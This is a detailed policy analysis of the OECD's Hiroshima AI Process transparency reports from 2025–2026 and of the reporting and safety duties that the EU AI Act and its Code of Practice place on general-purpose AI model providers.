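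Meta and Mistral AI had both helped to shape the framework, but neither filed in 2025. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had advised the OECD submitted a report. No reports came from three G7 countries: France, Italy and the United Kingdom. The four filers from the EU were MGOIT, the Danish video technology company Milestone and two German firms. Europeans could therefore learn a fair amount about American developers from the first round, but nothing about Mistral, the frontier developer in the EU's single market.

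### What companies said about their practices

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis by Perset and Fialho Esposito of the 20 reports it had by then. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* sums up the results in ten points, the most informative of which concern differences between types of company.

Large technology firms tended to look at systemic risks and had more advanced ways of evaluating them, while smaller organisations concentrated on the risks of their own sector. Some developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which require them to add safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Organisations commonly had testers attack their systems and used AI tools to test other AI. A few companies were looking at security problems that might come with artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches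 people at most tasks.

Companies that sell to consumers published descriptions of their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly put the information in contracts, which the public cannot read. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's earlier look at the first 19 reports, notes that training data was well documented for some models with openly available weights, but much less so by others, especially suppliers to business.

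Most companies told users when they were dealing with AI. Few had adopted technical methods such as watermarks or cryptographic signatures, and the larger firms that used them were still running trials. This is one of the more useful findings because companies admitted to limited progress on something the code asks them to do.

The OECD found that many companies used EU law and the OECD's own principles to classify risks. The journalist Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, also reported that companies named EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. The G7's voluntary reports were therefore an early source of evidence on the effect of the AI Act, before the Commission could enforce its rules for general-purpose models. But companies have good reason to tell European customers and regulators that they take EU law seriously, so the reports are better evidence of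 how companies want to be seen in Europe than of the Act's effects.

Other findings are weaker than they look. The OECD writes that investment in AI safety is "growing" and that incident management efforts are "expanding", but with no earlier round of reports for comparison, these trends rest on the companies' own accounts. The OECD also reports that all of the first 19 participants, from Google to a South Korean school, used several layers of protection against risk. Because they all gave the same favourable answer, readers can't use it to tell careful organisations from careless ones.

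The sample was also self-selected, since companies that were proud of their safety work had more reason to file. Perset and Fialho Esposito set out to describe the submissions, not to audit them. In its press release on the findings, the OECD (2025) was more confident and wrote that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, though the reports show only that the developers say they are.

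### Why companies filed, and why they objected to scores

In April and May 2025, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, researchers at Japanese universities, interviewed staff who had written the reports at 11 of the first 19 filers. The interviews were by video call and lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. Seven of the companies were Japanese and four were American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The interviewees spoke as individuals, and the researchers promised them anonymity.

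The design has some weaknesses. A few sessions brought several companies together, and participants may have been less frank in front of competitors. Some sessions ended before the researchers had asked everything. More seriously, all 11 companies were large. Eight other filers did not take part, mostly because they did not reply. They included Anthropic and all five small and medium-sized organisations that had filed by then.

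The interviewees had five different audiences in mind:

- international bodies, which they wanted to see that the company follows global norms
- governments and regulators, whose future rules they hoped to influence
- business customers, who need details for purchasing and contracts
- the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs
- their own colleagues.

Many mentioned the last of these benefits. To answer the questions, the legal, technical and management departments had to talk to each other and agree on who was responsible for what. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone outside the company reading the report. This matters because several interviewees said that few people inside or outside their company understood what the framework was for.

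They were also unsure how much detail to give and whether to write about models or the whole company. Some saw an advantage in the OECD's broad definition of advanced AI, because it let the form cover small language models and AI agents without a new version.

The sharpest disagreement came at a meeting in Tokyo on 3 June 2025, which most of the interviewees attended along with Japanese officials and academics. The researchers presented criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly that a simple score would discourage companies from taking part in a voluntary scheme. The OECD later added that a score could penalise honesty by ranking a company that admits a weakness below one that keeps quiet about it.

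The researchers largely accepted this. Eight days later, in slides for an OECD workshop, the University of Tokyo (2025) told auditors, rating agencies and journalists that the framework was not meant for ranking or scoring that ignores differences between companies' business models. Ema and colleagues proposed that each company state its intended audience at the start of its report, and suggested leaving external audits to other schemes.

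The companies that objected would have been the ones scored, so their view deserves somewhat less weight. But their point about honesty is sound when nobody checks the answers. A ranking of unverified statements would reward confident writing and favor developers with skilled communications teams.

This is a better argument against a crude ranking than against any comparison. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with strong safety practices gains little from a report if outsiders cannot see that it is ahead of its competitors, and that companies with gaps may resist comparison because it would show who is ahead. The OECD had also promised comparable information at the launch. If readers are not meant to compare the reports, it is hard to see how publishing them would put pressure on companies.

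### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same question

The section on risk evaluation includes a question about how each organisation tests whether a model is fit to move beyond the development stage. OpenAI and Anthropic published their answers within ten minutes of each other on 15 April 2025, each in a report titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
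|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Five paragraphs | One sentence |
| **Method** | People and automated tools attack the model before release | See a section of Anthropic's Transparency Hub |
| **Outside testers** | The US and UK AI safety institutes; METR and Apollo, two independent evaluators | None named |
| **Example** | GPT-4o: over 100 outside testers, 45 languages, 29 countries | None |
| **Result that would stop a release** | Not stated | Not stated |

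In its answer, OpenAI says that outsiders had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release, and names the organisations that have tested OpenAI's models. These statements are specific enough to check with the testers. The reader cannot tell from the form whether Anthropic does the same.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages on its safety practices, may well have contained more detail than OpenAI's five paragraphs, so the reference to it is not evidence that Anthropic tests less. But Anthropic can rewrite those pages at any time. Someone who follows the reference in 2026 may find a different text from the one Anthropic meant in April 2025, which defeats the purpose of a dated annual report. Anthropic answered more than 30 of the 39 questions with references like this one. It answered a few directly, such as the one on staff training, and its report evidently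 passed the OECD's check for completeness.

OpenAI's answer gives the number of testers and languages, which measures effort but doesn't show what the testers found. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, almost a year before the report, and OpenAI did not say whether it tested every later model the same way. It also wrote that red-team assessments "may also be carried out periodically", which does not commit it to repeating them.

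Elsewhere in the same section, OpenAI explained that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before further development. This is the most useful passage in the section because outsiders can hold the company to the rule, although OpenAI decides for itself what counts as sufficient. OpenAI also listed kinds of metrics, such as how often its systems flag an output, but gave no values.

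The only answers that a reader can line up exactly are those to the yes-or-no question about using incident reports. Both companies ticked yes.

A ministry choosing between the two developers could use the reports to decide what to ask each one, but not to judge which is more careful. For example, it could ask Anthropic who outside the company tests its models, and ask OpenAI what the testers of its latest model found.

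### Whether the loose form was worth it

Bogen and colleagues at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology made the most detailed criticism of the first round. They read the 24 reports, ran a survey that drew 110 responses, and interviewed developers, deployers, civil society groups and people who had designed the framework. Unlike Ema and colleagues, they also sought out organisations that had not filed.

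The survey used a convenience sample that the team recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the percentages don't describe any wider population. Researchers were the largest group. About half of the respondents said they were familiar with the framework but did not know it in detail. Awareness among businesses is probably lower, since people on mailing lists about AI are more likely than most to have heard of it.

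The study also has ties to companies it covers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports, and all give unrestricted donations to Brookings. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings. Joshua Meltzer, a co-author, contributed while he worked at Brookings and had moved to a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. The central findings are nevertheless hardly flattering to the donors.

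The team found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results that would show whether the programmes worked. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans and pilots. About a third relied heavily on links. The developers under the most public scrutiny could have answered in the greatest depth, but they sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and directed readers to documents of their own choosing.

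The answers from OpenAI and Anthropic support most of this. The OECD is partly to blame, as Bogen and colleagues acknowledge. Asking a company whether it has a privacy policy invites it to say only that it has one.

Defenders of the framework reply that the form had to be loose to get broad participation. They argue that compulsory figures on model tests would have made no sense for a telecoms operator or a school, and that such organisations would have stayed away. The range of filers gives this some support. Six of the 24 had fewer than 250 employees, and they included consultancies and Fayston Preparatory School. Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed also thought the vagueness had allowed more organisations to join.

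That evidence is weaker than it seems, because nobody tried a stricter form to see which companies would refuse it. Those interviewees all worked for large companies and could only guess at what small ones would have done. Some stakeholders told Bogen and colleagues the opposite, that open questions discourage companies because staff have to spend time working out what to include and how to present it. Small firms, which have the least time to spare, may find a short form with precise questions easier than one with open questions.

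The reply is also much stronger for some filers than for others. Thirteen of the 24 were large companies that had pledged before the launch, including five of the leading American AI developers. These companies had the staff to answer harder questions, and OpenAI and Anthropic already published test results in the documents that accompany their models. The looseness may have mattered for the other eleven. Their participation is welcome, but the public most needs information about frontier models, which filers such as a school in South Korea can't supply.

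Meta and Mistral AI stayed out of the first round even though the form was about as undemanding as it could be, so flexibility was not enough to bring in every important developer. A stricter form could still have driven away one or two others, because the framework is voluntary and a company that expects to compare badly can choose not to file.

The OECD could have varied the difficulty of its questions by asking developers of the most capable models for figures and keeping the open questions for the rest. Bogen and colleagues recommend something close to this, with different guidance for developers and deployers, some quantitative questions and possibly a lighter form for small organisations. They also recommend that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, and separate measures in force from those still planned. Separating the measures would take almost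 no effort, since a company would only have to add the date on which each practice began. Version 2.0 incorporated part of this advice in 2026.

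## Version 2.0 of the reporting framework, 2026

The OECD replaced its first form after little more than a year. By March 2026, it was streamlining the questions and inviting organisations to test a draft, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. Participants from seven countries tested it. The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May, at an event that the industry group Tech7 organised alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting (OECD, 2026).

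Version 2.0 keeps the same seven sections and reduces the number of questions from 39 to 31. The form is better organised but not obviously shorter, because it also has more than 40 lettered follow-ups. In the pilot, the OECD told participants to allow three to four hours, the same as for version 1.

### What the OECD changed

Under version 1, some companies answered as developers, others as deployers, and many mixed the two. Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, an organisation begins by stating its role. The OECD now distinguishes between model developers (which design and train models), application developers (which build products on top of those models) and deployers. Each question comes with a recommendation on who should answer it.

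The roles make only a limited difference, because the OECD recommends 21 of the 31 questions to all three groups. Deployers can skip another nine, on subjects such as secure testing and rewards for people who report flaws. Only one question, about the sources of training data, is for model developers alone. A company can select all three roles, but the form has no separate space for its answers in each. A bank comparing two suppliers can still see which roles each had in mind when answering.

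The second change is that many questions now start with tick boxes, followed by space for an explanation. Hersey had reported in 2025 that the earlier form's lack of structure was partly responsible for the wide variation between reports. In one question, the OECD asks how organisations "define and/or classify" AI risks, and the options include an internal classification, outside frameworks and extra safety measures once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The question on finding risks lists 17 practices, such as outside red-teaming and automated monitoring.

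In its summary of a handbook for new filers, *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要*, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explains the new format as a way to bring in smaller firms. For each question, the handbook describes common answers and good practice from the first round. This will save small companies time, but it also makes it easier to write answers similar to everyone else's.

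Readers can use the checkboxes to count how many organisations report a practice, but not to judge how well each one carries it out. For example, a developer that gives outside testers three months with a new model ticks the same box as a start-up that hires a consultant for an afternoon.

The OECD also improved many of the yes-or-no questions. In 2025 it asked companies which of several kinds of safety information they published, and Anthropic replied in one sentence that all of it was public. Companies now tick each kind separately and give links. A company that says it trains its staff in risk management must also describe how.

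The most valuable addition may be a follow-up question about the decision to deploy a model or system. The OECD asks who has the authority to decide, what evidence and criteria they need, who must sign off, and which safeguards must be in place. In 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stated in its answer on testing what result would stop a release. A developer could still respond in general terms, but the omission would be easier to see.

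Another follow-up concerns "thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'". The OECD refers here to the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made in 2024. Organisations without formal thresholds may describe their policies or decision criteria instead. This exception is sensible for a small deployer, but frontier developers can use it too.

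The third change links the form to the OECD's online catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI. Almost every question has a field for the tools or metrics an organisation currently uses, and organisations can propose new ones for the catalogue. This partly answers the complaint that companies described their testing too vaguely, because an outside expert can look up a named tool and judge whether it suits the purpose. However, companies do not have to report their scores on the tests they name.

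### Questions about AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out a task with some independence, for example by searching the web, running code or buying something. Version 1 had no question about agents. The OECD now asks, "Do you develop or deploy agentic AI systems", and organisations that answer yes choose from several types of control:

- limits on what the agent can do, such as which tools it may use
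- human approval for sensitive actions, or a way to interrupt the agent
- monitoring for unusual behaviour, including between several agents
- logs of the agent's actions

The list also has a box for "Not currently implemented". A company can answer "No" to many of the yes-or-no questions, but no other list of safeguards has a box for having none in place. In the others, the company can at most tick "Not applicable", which could mean either that it doesn't need the safeguards or that it needs them but lacks them.

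In other questions, the OECD asks how organisations identify risks from agents that interact with each other, whether they can cut short a sequence of actions after release, and whether they tell users when a system acts on their behalf. It doesn't ask what the agents are for, how much access they have or how often someone has had to stop one. Two companies could therefore give identical answers even if one runs an agent that sorts internal documents and the other sells agents that can make payments.

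### What the OECD left out

The OECD followed Bogen and colleagues' advice to give different guidance for different roles, but adopted few of their other recommendations. It added no place to note which answers an auditor has examined. It asks for current tools in the catalogue field, but a company can still describe its policies without saying when they took effect.

The only figures the OECD requests about an organisation's own work are its size and an estimate of the staff time and money its compliance activities take, and both are optional. It still doesn't ask for test results, the number of incidents in the past year, or which models the answers cover. Questions about incidents remain spread over three sections, and two questions on technical standards have nearly the same list of checkboxes.

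Some of the checkboxes are closer to legal arguments than to safeguards. On copyright, a developer can tick a box to state that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of data, or that it prepares data in a "transformative" way. Both terms are common in American disputes about fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Readers can learn from these answers how the company would defend itself in court, but little about where its data came from.

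In version 2.0, the OECD also removed the word "bias", which appeared in three questions in version 1, and references to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which appeared in two. It did not mention these changes at the launch. The OECD still asks about fairness and about different outcomes for different groups of users, but the new wording will make it harder to compare a company's answers from one year to the next.

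### Who pledged and who filed

By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new form. Many were small French firms such as Wintics and reciTAL. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and the Canadian developer Cohere had also pledged, but Anthropic, Meta and xAI had not.

The OECD received 31 reports between June and September, and its public list dates all of them to 2 October 2026. OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere filed reports as they had promised. Anthropic also filed, and Google very probably did. On 30 November, the list had no 2026 report from Amazon, Mistral AI, Meta or xAI. Mistral had not taken part in the first round but had pledged to file in this one.

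| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports filed June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 9 |
| Japan | 9 | 7 |
| United States | 7 | 6 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Italy and the United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Other countries | 5 | 4 |

Four more reports followed in November, from France, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

Only about 20 of the organisations on the May list of pledges had filed by the end of November, compared with all 13 that pledged before the first launch. Several large French companies, including Capgemini and Sopra Steria, had still not filed, though RATP, a public body, had.

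Sixteen of the 31 organisations had already reported in 2025. Of the 15 newcomers, nine were French, and only Cohere was known for building large general-purpose models. The new form therefore attracted new participants, but hardly any of the companies whose models cause the most serious safety concerns.

The OECD first set 1 September as the deadline for inclusion in its next full analysis. On 23 November 2026, Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo published *Inside AI risk management*, a first look at the 31 reports. They write that the OECD will now use reports that arrive by 15 January 2027, and that the mix of boxes and text makes reported practices easier to compare.

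### First results on agents

A second analysis, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* of 1 December, gives an idea of the information the new format can provide. Russo and Choi found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Some have a handful of internal research agents, while others have put agents into thousands of product releases. Their uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces.

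| Reported by organisations that build or deploy agents | Number out of 26 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
| A description of how their risk management covers agents throughout the life cycle | 16 | 62% |
| Risk assessments of the whole system, including tools, data and connections | 8 | 31% |

The last row is the most important because an agent's risk depends heavily on what it can reach. A model that writes a wrong sentence in a chat window does limited harm, but the same model with access to a company's payment system can send money to the wrong account. An organisation that tests only the model would miss this risk. Even small organisations seem able to check for it, since one firm with fewer than ten employees reported checking each tool "for its agentic surface, which connectors and tools it can reach".

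Fewer organisations report a practice when they have to explain more about it. Ticking a box for agent-specific practices takes little effort, but an organisation has to have thought about a system-wide assessment to describe one. This is a good reason to trust the written answers more than the ticked boxes. Some of the other 18 organisations may still consider the wider system but have left it out of their answers.

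Version 1 could not have produced these figures, because a free-text answer that didn't mention agents could have meant anything. Six of the 26 organisations that use agents report no specific way of identifying the risks, which is at least a mild warning. But Russo and Choi's totals count every organisation equally, and readers have to open OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports to find out whether they are among the eight.

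### A complete report with little in it

The sharpest criticism of forms like this one comes from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether 200 of the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. The sample consisted of the top 100 companies and a random 100 from the next 900. The team used a language model to sort through annual reports and other public documents, and people checked every classification.

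Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The team estimates that the same is true of 62% of the largest 1,000, plus or minus about eight percentage points. Companies that did acknowledge risks tended to name familiar ones, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities or a race between developers at the expense of safety, though a panel of 272 experts considered both among the most severe risks.

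The study excludes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not publicly traded when the team drew its sample in December 2025. It may also miss risks that companies manage but don't write about. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, although the team states that the bank did not influence the results.

Saeri and colleagues describe the Hiroshima framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". Their main conclusion is that companies should state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. Version 2.0 doesn't require this either. The OECD asks how an organisation classifies risks, but not for a mandatory list of them. In the follow-up on severe risks, organisations "may" give examples of situations in which their systems could be intolerably dangerous. Another question has a table for safety measures, but its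 rows are stages such as "Deploy" and "Operate and monitor", so readers can't match a measure to a risk.

Suppose that an invented company, Brightwell, sells hospitals a chatbot that answers patients' questions about appointments and medicines. It bought the underlying model from a larger developer. Part of its report might look like this:

| Subject of the question | Brightwell's answer |
|---|---|
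| Classifying risks | Ticks "internal taxonomy" and names ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI |
| Severe risks | "We have no formal thresholds. Senior managers review severe risks individually." |
| Finding risks | Ticks internal red-teaming, expert judgement and incident reports |
| Deciding on a release | "The product committee approves each release once it is satisfied with the test results and safeguards." |
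| Measures during operation | "Continuous monitoring and regular reviews" |
| Controls on agents | Ticks human oversight and logging |

Every answer could be true, and if Brightwell filled in the rest in the same way, its report would pass the OECD's check for completeness. But a hospital would not learn from it whether Brightwell had considered that the chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose, or whether its testers had tried to make it do so.

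A single, more specific entry would help the hospital more than the whole table: "Risk: wrong advice on doses. Measure: the chatbot passes all questions about doses to a nurse. Result: it failed to do so in four of 500 test conversations." The hospital could ask about the four failures and decide whether they were acceptable.

Some companies would be more careful about what they write, and a few might not file, if they thought an admission like this could be used against them by a competitor or in court. To ease this concern, the OECD could start with a standard list of risks and ask only whether each is relevant and what the company does about it, without test results. The Hiroshima code already contains such a list for frontier developers.

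Saeri and colleagues recommend such a standard list, with additions for a company's sector and role. They point to climate reporting, where a common framework in 2017 made companies' reports more comparable and later became part of mandatory standards. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, they cut emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors. This is encouraging for reporting in general, but it is weaker evidence that better questions on a voluntary form would change what AI companies do, because the UK reporting was mandatory.

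### Small firms and frontier developers

The OECD widened the framework to reach beyond large model developers and to get more organisations to use AI. Yasushi Masaki, its deputy secretary-general, said in the OECD's launch announcement that reports from a broad range of organisations would "contribute to the adoption of AI across industries, sectors and firms of all sizes". Promoting adoption is a reasonable aim for an economic organisation, but it is different from finding out whether the strongest models are safe.

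France probably had a similar interest. It held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch, and no French company had reported in the first round. A start-up such as Karavela or OneTreck can now appear on an official list next to OpenAI and Microsoft without paying for an audit. A government that wants to promote its AI industry has reason to support such an arrangement, but France's motive is an inference from the timing and the names on the list.

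Salesforce, an American business software company that contributed to both versions, supports the wider scope. Paula Goldman, its chief ethical and humane use officer, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that each new layer between the model developer and the user can make it less clear who is accountable. She sees differing national rules as the main obstacle to responsible adoption and wants a common framework. Salesforce has a commercial interest in one, because it sells AI agents to businesses in many countries and would spend less on one widely accepted report than on many different ones. An OECD report does not replace a filing under any other system, including the EU's, although several boxes refer to the EU Code of Practice.

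Goldman is nevertheless right that model developers cannot answer for everything. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a vision model that a hospital uses to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer uses to inspect returned goods. The hospital has to worry about mistakes on darker skin, while the retailer has to worry about fraud. Neither trained the model, but each decides how to use it, and the developer may know little about either use. Their finding that most large companies acknowledge no AI risk also suggests that a form for deployers fills a gap.

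The wider scope helps readers compare similar organisations. A hospital can compare two chatbot suppliers more easily when both have completed the same checklist, and a small firm can see what its competitors report. The wider scope does not help readers compare a frontier developer with a public transport company, and an average across the two is not useful.

The OECD risks treating a rising number of reports as success. After 25 reports in all of 2025, another 31 followed in four months, but the second group did not include one from Amazon, and the public still had none from Meta, Mistral AI or xAI. If the OECD spends its limited staff time recruiting another 30 small firms, it will have less time to press these four companies to report.

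The needs of small firms also seem to have kept the questions easy. A deployer can't report how a model performed in tests for dangerous capabilities, so questions meant for every firm can't cover those results. But the OECD had already sorted its questions by role, so it could have spared small firms and put five or six harder questions to model developers alone. These could have covered the company's latest major model, the most serious risks it had tested for, the results, and what would have stopped the release.

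The OECD can correct part of this without changing the form. Organisations state their role and can state their size, so the analysis that follows the January deadline could give separate figures for model developers, application developers and deployers. It could also name the frontier developers that report a practice and those that do not, since there are so few on the list and their answers are already public.

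## What the EU AI Act makes frontier developers report

Meta, Mistral AI and xAI had still not filed a report with the OECD by the end of November 2026. Reporting to the OECD is voluntary, but the AI Act's reporting requirements are mandatory. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters and whether or not it charges for the model.

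The EU changed large parts of the Act in the summer of 2026 to make compliance easier. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change model providers' duties or the Commission's powers to enforce them. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models released before that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

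### From the training run to the release

For the most capable models, the first duty can begin during training, because the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission from when it knows that the model will pass 10^25 operations. A chip of the kind that trained many models in 2024 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand chips would need 12 days at full speed, or about a month at the efficiency developers usually achieve.

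The threshold will probably catch many more models than the EU intended. The independent experts who led drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice on systemic risk, assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, and give providers a quick way to contest the classification.

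The duties described next also apply to providers of smaller models. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk.

Before releasing a model, the provider has to prepare technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including evaluation results. It keeps the documentation up to date and provides it only when the AI Office asks. Providers that have signed the Code of Practice keep it for at least ten years after the model's release. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy and deals with the AI Office.

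Providers give firms that build on the model a separate set of information, so that these firms understand what it can do and can meet their own legal duties. Signatories of the Code publish contact details that firms can use to request this information. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation, unless the model carries systemic risk.

The AI Office has opened a channel for business customers to complain if they think a model provider has fallen short on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese business news report. This helps a regulator with few staff, because an engineer connecting a model to a product will often be the first to notice a missing specification.

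Every provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used to train the model. The Commission's template for the summary, also from July 2025, covers the main datasets and how the provider processed them. For material from the web, the provider names the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content collected. A national newspaper can therefore probably find out whether a developer used its website, but a local paper whose site falls outside the top 10% cannot. Neither paper can see from the summary which articles the developer copied.

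Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The Act describes each duty in only a sentence or two, so a developer could not tell from the Act alone how many tests are enough or which results should stop a release.

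### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Commission published the EU Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill in this detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose AI models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models carry systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but it has legal effects. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act until a European harmonised standard is available, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Following the Code is not a complete defence. For example, a company that follows the copyright chapter can still lose a copyright case, because the courts interpret copyright law.

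The July 2026 amendments kept the Code voluntary. The original Act allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, which would have been the simplest way to bind companies that had refused to sign. Legislators removed that option. The Commission must still assess whether codes of practice cover the duties in the Act and publish its conclusions.

The Commission's first list of signatories to the code of practice, from 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the documentation and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the code, and no Chinese developer was on the list.

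Mistral and xAI had therefore agreed to give the AI Office detailed safety documents, although neither had publicly answered the OECD's much easier questions. They may prefer to report confidentially. They also had more to gain from signing the Code than from answering the OECD, because the duties behind the Code apply to them whether or not they sign.

News reports sometimes give a much larger number of signatories. The "more than 180 organizations" in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

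### One framework per company, one report per model

Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory writes two main documents. The safety framework describes how the company manages systemic risk across all its models. The model report describes how it applied the framework to a particular model.

The framework has to include:

- the points during development at which the company runs quick extra tests, for example after a certain amount of training
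- levels of risk that the company can measure, including at least one that none of its models has reached
- the safeguards it would need at each level
- an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far
- whether and how governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead
- who in the company is responsible for what

The estimate is perhaps the most unusual item on this list. Suppose a developer's next level for biological risk is a model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The developer has to tell the AI Office when it expects to build such a model, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities. If several developers gave similar dates, governments would have some time to prepare.

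The company has to divide responsibility for systemic risk among four roles. For example, a board committee might oversee systemic risk, senior managers might be responsible for the risks that come from their work, a risk officer might support and monitor those managers, and internal auditors might check the results. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist, came out on 28 October 2026, more than a year after the Code and almost three months after the Commission could begin to enforce the rules.

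Before releasing a model, the company does a full assessment in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Every signatory has to consider four risks: offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company describes the results, the safeguards and any outside evaluations in the model report, which it submits before the model goes on the market.

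The deadlines leave the AI Office little time to read a framework before the model is released. Suppose a new provider notifies the Commission on 15 March 2027 that its first model has crossed the threshold, and plans to release it on 20 April. It has to finalise its framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the release, so by 6 April. It then has five business days, until 13 April, to give the AI Office the full text, which could leave the Office only one week before the release.

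The provider doesn't have to wait for a reply from the AI Office, because the Act has no licensing system for models. The Office can object, but the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable and when to release the model.

A signatory must also review its framework at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a major change in a model's abilities. Each new version comes with a list of changes and the reasons for them, so the AI Office can see when a company has relaxed one of its own rules.

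### Who can read the documents

| Document | Main reader | When | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification that a model has crossed the threshold | Commission | Within two weeks | No, but the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk |
| Technical documentation | AI Office | On request | No, though the Code encourages it |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Those firms | Within 14 days of a request, under the Code | No, though the Code encourages it |
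| Summary of training content | Everyone | At release | Yes |
| Safety framework | AI Office | Within five business days of its adoption | Sometimes, as a summary |
| Model report | AI Office | Before release | Sometimes, as a summary |

The AI Office has to keep these documents confidential, so a company can include details that should not be made public, such as exactly how its testers got a model to give instructions for a nerve agent.

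The rule on publication is weaker. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish anything for models that count as "similarly safe or safer" than a model they have already assessed. The company first judges whether publication is necessary, and it has an interest in the answer. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents with their major models, so the rule matters most for companies that don't.

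### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Only the Commission can enforce these duties, so national regulators can't fine a company for a poor model report. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German AI news site, points out that the Commission can request documents, test models and order safeguards, and can also order a provider to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

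Before issuing an order, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider, which can offer commitments. The Commission can then make these binding. Most disputes will probably end this way, since a negotiated fix is quicker than a court case and less embarrassing for the company.

A recall is the most severe of these measures, and its effect depends on how the developer distributes the model. If people use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can cut off European customers within hours. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone may have a copy, and an order to the developer cannot recover those copies.

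A hypothetical developer with a worldwide annual turnover of €30 billion that refused to let the Commission test its model could be fined up to €900 million, because 3% of its turnover is more than the fixed amount of €15 million. The actual fine would depend on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is the fixed amount, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of its annual turnover.

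The same maximum fine applies to false, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that has skipped a safety test has good reason not to hide this from the AI Office, because hiding it could bring a separate fine.

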